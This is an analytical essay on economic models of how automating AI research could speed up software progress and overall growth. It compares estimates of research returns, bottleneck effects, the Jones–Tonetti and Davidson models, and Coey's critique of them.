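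Neither count includes all the relevant research. Counting papers on language models leaves out ideas from other fields, such as a technique from image recognition that transformers use. Counting OpenAI's spending leaves out the university research that the company draws on. If outside research grows more slowly than a company's own effort, leaving it out makes r look too low. The number of research and engineering staff across the whole AI sector grows by only about 23 percent a year, and using that figure would raise Tadepalli's estimate of efficiency returns from 1.07 to more than 4.

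The estimates also measure different kinds of progress. Most concern the computing power needed to train a model, but the number of AI researchers depends on the computing power needed to run one. Forethought's range is higher because it also includes improvements made after the main training run and abilities that earlier models lacked. Each of these might double r, though that figure is a judgement rather than a measurement.

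Forethought lowers its range to 0.5 to 2 when the stock of hardware is fixed, partly because AI researchers would have less computing power for experiments. Ho and Whitfill's larger reduction, to a third of the original value, would bring every central estimate in the table under 1.

### How fast an explosion would be

The acceleration can be very slow even with an r above one. Chan and colleagues calculate that fully automated AI research could become ten times as fast within about a year and a half. They use an r of about 1.4, the average across three fields, and assume that the first doubling of efficiency takes 4.5 months.

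Their calculation also uses a λ of 1.4, so doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace. Duplicated work would keep the pace from doubling. The table repeats the calculation with no duplication (λ = 1) and with substantial duplication (λ = 0.5).

| r | Time until progress is ten times as fast, λ = 1 | Time, λ = 0.5 | Gain in efficiency by then, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.07 | 7.6 years | 15 years | 2 quadrillion times |
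| 1.2 | 3.1 years | 6.0 years | 1 million times |
| 1.4 | 1.9 years | 3.6 years | 3,200 times |
| 1.9 | 1.2 years | 2.2 years | 130 times |

With Tadepalli's central value of 1.07, software would have to become about two quadrillion times as efficient before progress was ten times as fast, and that large a gain in efficiency may be physically impossible. Growth at this value meets the formal definition of an explosion but would look much like ordinary exponential growth. Some of the 49 percent of simulations in which both conditions hold are similarly mild.

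Progress could also be very fast without an explosion. Forethought considers a case where r is 0.7 and AI researchers are so numerous at first that software doubles in capacity within a month. Each doubling takes about 35 percent longer than the one before, but software becomes roughly 30 times better in a little under a year.

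## From faster research to faster economic growth

Software accounts for only about 2 percent of US output, so a 30-fold improvement in software would raise the economy's productivity by far less than 30-fold. According to Jones and Tonetti, if everything that software does today became free and unlimited, output would rise by about 2 percent at a σ of 0.5. Better AI would raise growth far more by taking over other work, or by speeding up research in the rest of the economy.

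Jones and Tonetti also consider unlimited machine labour for all cognitive work, which they put at a third of output. Output rises by just under a fifth with their σ of 0.3, and more than triples with a σ of 0.75. The calculation excludes any effect on research and assumes that the replaced workers stay idle. If they were just as productive at the remaining tasks, output would rise by nearly 80 percent even with σ at 0.3.

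Earlier inventions sped up research too. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes Charles Jones as noting that many of the great technologies since the 1870s automated part of the work of finding new ideas, for example through better scientific instruments. Yet US income per person kept growing at about 2 percent a year. In slides from May 2026, Jones suggests that these inventions may have kept growth from slowing down, and that AI could be the next in the series. That is possible, but none of the earlier inventions could do most of the tasks in research, so they provide little evidence about the effects of a technology that can.

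### The double bottleneck

Benjamin Jones describes a "double bottleneck" between AI and economic growth. Slow tasks limit progress in each field of research, and the fields that progress slowly limit productivity across the economy.

The second limit is a shift in spending. When an industry's productivity grows quickly, its products get cheaper. If other products cannot easily replace those of the slow industries, the fast industry's share of spending falls, and its productivity gains add less to overall growth. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, after William Baumol, who described it in the 1960s.

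Suppose faster research raises productivity growth from 1.2 to 12 percent a year in industries that account for half of all spending, while growth in the other industries stays at 1.2 percent. In the table, σ measures how easily the products of the fast industries can replace those of the slow ones.

| Years after the change | Growth of the whole economy's productivity, σ = 1 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.3 |
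|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.6% | 6.6% | 6.6% |
| 10 | 6.6% | 5.2% | 4.7% |
| 20 | 6.6% | 3.9% | 3.2% |
| 50 | 6.6% | 1.9% | 1.4% |

With σ at 0.5, the fast industries make up only 6 percent of spending after 50 years, and overall growth has fallen most of the way back to its old rate. The economy is still about 3.5 times as productive as it would otherwise have been. The example is optimistic in assuming that new ideas never get harder to find in the fast industries.

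Speeding up the whole economy tenfold is much harder than speeding up a few fields tenfold. If half the economy kept growing at its old rate, productivity in the other half would have to grow 19 times as fast as before, and that figure would rise as the faster half's share of spending fell.

Benjamin Jones sees the same problem in health. People depend on many organs, so a cure for heart disease leaves them exposed to cancer and dementia. Living much longer requires progress against nearly all major diseases, though partial success would still be very valuable. Conversable Economist suggests that AI research's effect on health could matter more for people's well-being than its effect on economic growth.

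### What past automation contributed

Jones and Tonetti measure how much bottlenecks have mattered in the past by splitting productivity growth into two parts:

productivity growth = baseline + machines' share of income × (machine improvement − human improvement)

The baseline is growth from every source except machines' productivity growing faster than people's, so it includes people getting better at their tasks. For US private business between 1950 and 2023, it was about −0.1 percent a year. Machines' share of income averaged 35 percent, and their productivity grew 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people's. Multiplying these two figures and adding the baseline gives roughly the actual growth rate of 1.2 percent a year.

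This explains why freezing automation at its 1950 level would have removed 87 percent of later productivity growth. Machines did about a third of tasks in 1950 and four fifths in 2023. If they had kept improving but still did only the same third of tasks, their work would have become so cheap that their share of income would have fallen to almost nothing, instead of reaching 42 percent. Further improvements would then have added almost nothing to growth.

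Freezing automation in 1987 would have reduced later growth by at least half in the car and retail industries, but by only 20 percent in the computer industry. Baseline growth in computers was 9 percent a year, so that industry depended less on automating more tasks.

The 87 percent is a lower bound within the model, but the model's inputs are uncertain. The loss is 57 percent if σ is 0.1 and 134 percent if σ is 0.5, in which case productivity would have fallen. The choice of 0.3 is based on studies of how easily capital replaces labour, most of which give values between 0.3 and 0.7. Jones and Tonetti treat these values as upper limits because the studies also capture the effect of tasks moving from people to machines.

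The result depends even more on ChatGPT's estimates of which tasks were automated and when. Jones and Tonetti call this measurement "heroic". If the true pace of automation were half what ChatGPT estimated, the machines' lead over people would shrink from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and the method could no longer show a sizeable loss from freezing automation. The 87 percent figure is therefore less certain than the general point that better machines help most when they also take on new tasks.

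### Simulated paths for growth

For their projections, Jones and Tonetti assume that goods and ideas come from complementary tasks. Companies spend a fixed share of output on research, and research requires the same mix of tasks as producing goods, so the same process automates both. New ideas make machines much better and people slightly better, and machines take over a task once they can do it more cheaply than people. Automation raises output, which funds more research and leads to more automation.

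The returns to research, r, are one third, σ is 0.3, and people get 0.5 percent better at their tasks each year. The two main scenarios differ in how fast machines improve. The table uses the March 2026 version of the paper, whose simulations start in 2020.

| | Machines improve as in business overall | Machines improve as in the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' lead over people | 3.6 points a year | 9.5 points a year |
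| Strength of feedback (above 1, growth explodes) | 0.95 | 2.06 |
| Growth at the start | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Growth in 2040 | Slightly above 2% | Nearly 10% |
| Income per person in 2060, relative to the old trend | 13% higher | Infinite |

The slow scenario is close to the threshold for an explosion. With feedback of 0.95 and population growth of 1 percent, the economy eventually grows by 19 percent a year. But the transition is so slow that growth is only 2.5 percent in 2075. An eventual growth rate can therefore be a poor guide to growth over the next fifty years.

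The fast scenario requires machines throughout the economy, including those that care for patients and wire buildings, to improve as quickly as those in the computer industry. It also requires machines to take over the last tasks. If people kept 3 percent of tasks forever, growth would eventually fall to 0.5 percent a year, the rate at which people improve. In the slow scenario, whether people keep those tasks makes no visible difference for about 75 years.

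The projections have changed between versions. The January draft put output 19 percent above trend in 2060, while the March version put it 13 percent above. Charles Jones's May slides show a steeper fast scenario in which growth reaches 13 percent, and *weak links and limits to economic growth* gives 2040 as the year growth reaches that rate.

The fast scenario's dates deserve little weight, because it has the US economy growing by more than 4 percent a year from 2020, which did not happen. The more useful result is that incomes take about 40 years to become infinite even after machines everywhere start to improve at the rate the scenario assumes.

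### Feedback between fields of research

The calibration by Davidson and colleagues produces much faster growth. Their model has separate sectors for research on AI software, chips and other technology, and progress in one sector can speed up research in the others. Higher output also pays for more research. In the version without bottlenecks, growth explodes if AI automates 13 percent of tasks in every sector, or 20 percent of tasks in chip research alone. Fully automating software research alone is only just enough to reach the threshold.

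A simplified calculation shows where these numbers come from. The amount of AI labour equals the number of chips, times the performance of each chip, times the efficiency of the software. Suppose AI does a share a of the research in some field. With σ at one, 1 percent more AI labour raises research effort in that field by a percent, and eventually raises the level of its technology by r × a percent. If that technology is software or chips, the improvement adds to AI labour again. For these two fields together:

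strength of feedback = a(software) × r(software) + a(chips) × r(chips)

Growth accelerates if the total is above 1. For software, r is roughly 1, so full automation gives a total of about 1. For chips, the estimate of r from Moore's law is about 5, so 20 percent automation is enough to reach the same total.

Chip research contributes so much because new ideas for chips are getting harder to find only slowly. Better chips also increase the supply of AI labour for every kind of research, including research on chips. For other technology, r is about a third, so automating a fifth of that research would add at most 0.1 to the total.

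If AI takes over 13 percent of tasks everywhere, software and chips contribute 0.78 to the feedback. The rest comes from other technology and from the richer economy's ability to buy more machines.

Combining sectors makes the threshold easier to reach. Fully automating software research and automating 5 percent of chip research brings the simplified total to 1.25. In a simulation by Davidson and colleagues, full automation of software research and 5 percent automation in the other sectors leads to a singularity within six years.

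AI could plausibly do a fifth of chip research, given that US chip companies spend 64 percent of their research budgets on labour. But if half of the progress in chips came from advances in other industries, r would be 2.5 instead of 5, and the threshold for chip research alone would be 40 percent.

### Where the models disagree

The calibration above sets σ to one, so a small automated share can keep raising research effort without limit. If σ is 0.5, automating a fixed 20 percent of chip research could raise effort by a factor of at most 1.56. Because r is so high, chips would end up about nine times as good as otherwise, but progress would then return to its old pace. Automating 20 percent of the research can therefore produce an explosion or a one-off gain, depending on σ.

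Fast enough automation can offset a low σ, as Davidson and colleagues argue. Jones and Tonetti give an approximate formula for the strength of feedback that includes both, where x is the percentage of people's remaining tasks that machines take over each year:

strength of feedback ≈ [0.5 + x/(1 − σ)] / 3

The 0.5 is the yearly improvement in people's work, and the 3 is initial growth in total output, both in percent. The table shows the formula's results for other values of σ, with everything else kept the same.

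| Share of remaining tasks automated each year | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7% (business overall) | 1.0 | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| 4% (computer industry) | 2.1 | 2.8 | 4.6 |

Raising σ from 0.3 to 0.7 strengthens the feedback about as much as switching from the slow pace of automation to the fast one. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* attributes the slow growth in Jones's model almost entirely to σ, but in the table, the assumed pace of automation appears just as important.

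At least one field, AI research, is being automated much faster. Anthropic measured a rise in the share of its research that Claude leads between February and August 2026. At 4 percent of remaining tasks a year, that rise would have taken about seven years. But one would expect automation to be fastest there, and the double bottleneck depends on the slowest fields.

The disagreement about those fields is largely about physical work. *weak links* predicts that robots will be able to do general-purpose labour as well as a typical person around the end of this decade, and argues that σ stops mattering once people are no longer the weak link. That conclusion follows for the limits that human labour creates, but the timing is more speculative because it extends a trend in computer-based tasks to physical ones. The post also predicts that other weak links, such as energy, will limit growth after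 that.

### Directing research at the slowest tasks

Dominic Coey objects in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* that Jones and Tonetti's model doesn't allow for innovation aimed at bottlenecks. All ideas go into a single stock, which improves machines on every task in a fixed pattern. In reality, companies have a strong incentive to work on their bottlenecks.

The double-bottleneck example shows how large that incentive is. After 50 years with σ at 0.5, the slow industries account for 94 percent of spending, so a 1 percent improvement in their productivity is worth about 15 times as much as a 1 percent improvement in the fast ones. A company with millions of AI researchers would have good reason to move most of them to the slow industries.

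This is a good objection to the simulations, but it applies less to the historical accounting, which already assumes that companies first automate tasks with above-average labour costs. Jones and Tonetti also acknowledge that research effort would probably have shifted if machines had been unable to take over new tasks after 1950. Their freeze calculation does not account for this shift, so it may exaggerate the loss.

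Moving researchers to a slow field helps only if research there is productive. At the economy-wide r of 0.32, ten times as much research effort would eventually raise a field's productivity to just over twice its original level. The effect could be smaller where progress depends on slow experiments, and larger if the field was slow only because few people had worked on it. The value of r for the tasks left after AI takes over the rest matters more than the strength of the incentive, but nobody has measured it.

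Coey has other objections to the model:

- It has no separate feedback loop for AI, because it does not distinguish ideas about AI from other ideas.
- Its parameters come from the past. AI may make it easier for scientists to combine earlier work and to search for new ideas, which would raise r.
- It has no digital workers, whose numbers could grow through investment in AI while the human workforce grows slowly.
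- Machines replace people on a task or leave them alone. In practice, people often work with AI, which could make them much better at the tasks they keep.

A small change in parameters could change the outcome. Feedback in the slow scenario is 0.95 and is proportional to r, so raising r from 0.33 to 0.36 would cross the threshold, although the acceleration would still take many decades. The rate at which people improve at unautomated tasks matters most if some tasks are never automated, because long-run growth then equals that rate. Jones and Tonetti set it at 0.5 percent by judgement. If AI raised it to 3 percent, growth would settle above today's rate even with permanent bottlenecks.

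Coey was responding to the January draft. The March version, dated 18 days after the criticism, includes the scenario based on the computer industry. This partly addresses the complaint about relying on the past, because machines in that scenario improve far faster than they have in the economy as a whole. But the model still has one stock of ideas and no separate loop for AI.

Coey concedes that extensions are much easier to suggest than to build. Davidson and colleagues have built one, a model in which software and chips have their own feedback loops. In their model, treating AI research separately can bring an explosion forward by decades, but the six-year result also depends on setting σ to one. Combining their sectors with a σ of 0.3 and research that can shift towards the slowest tasks would show how much of the difference comes from each assumption.
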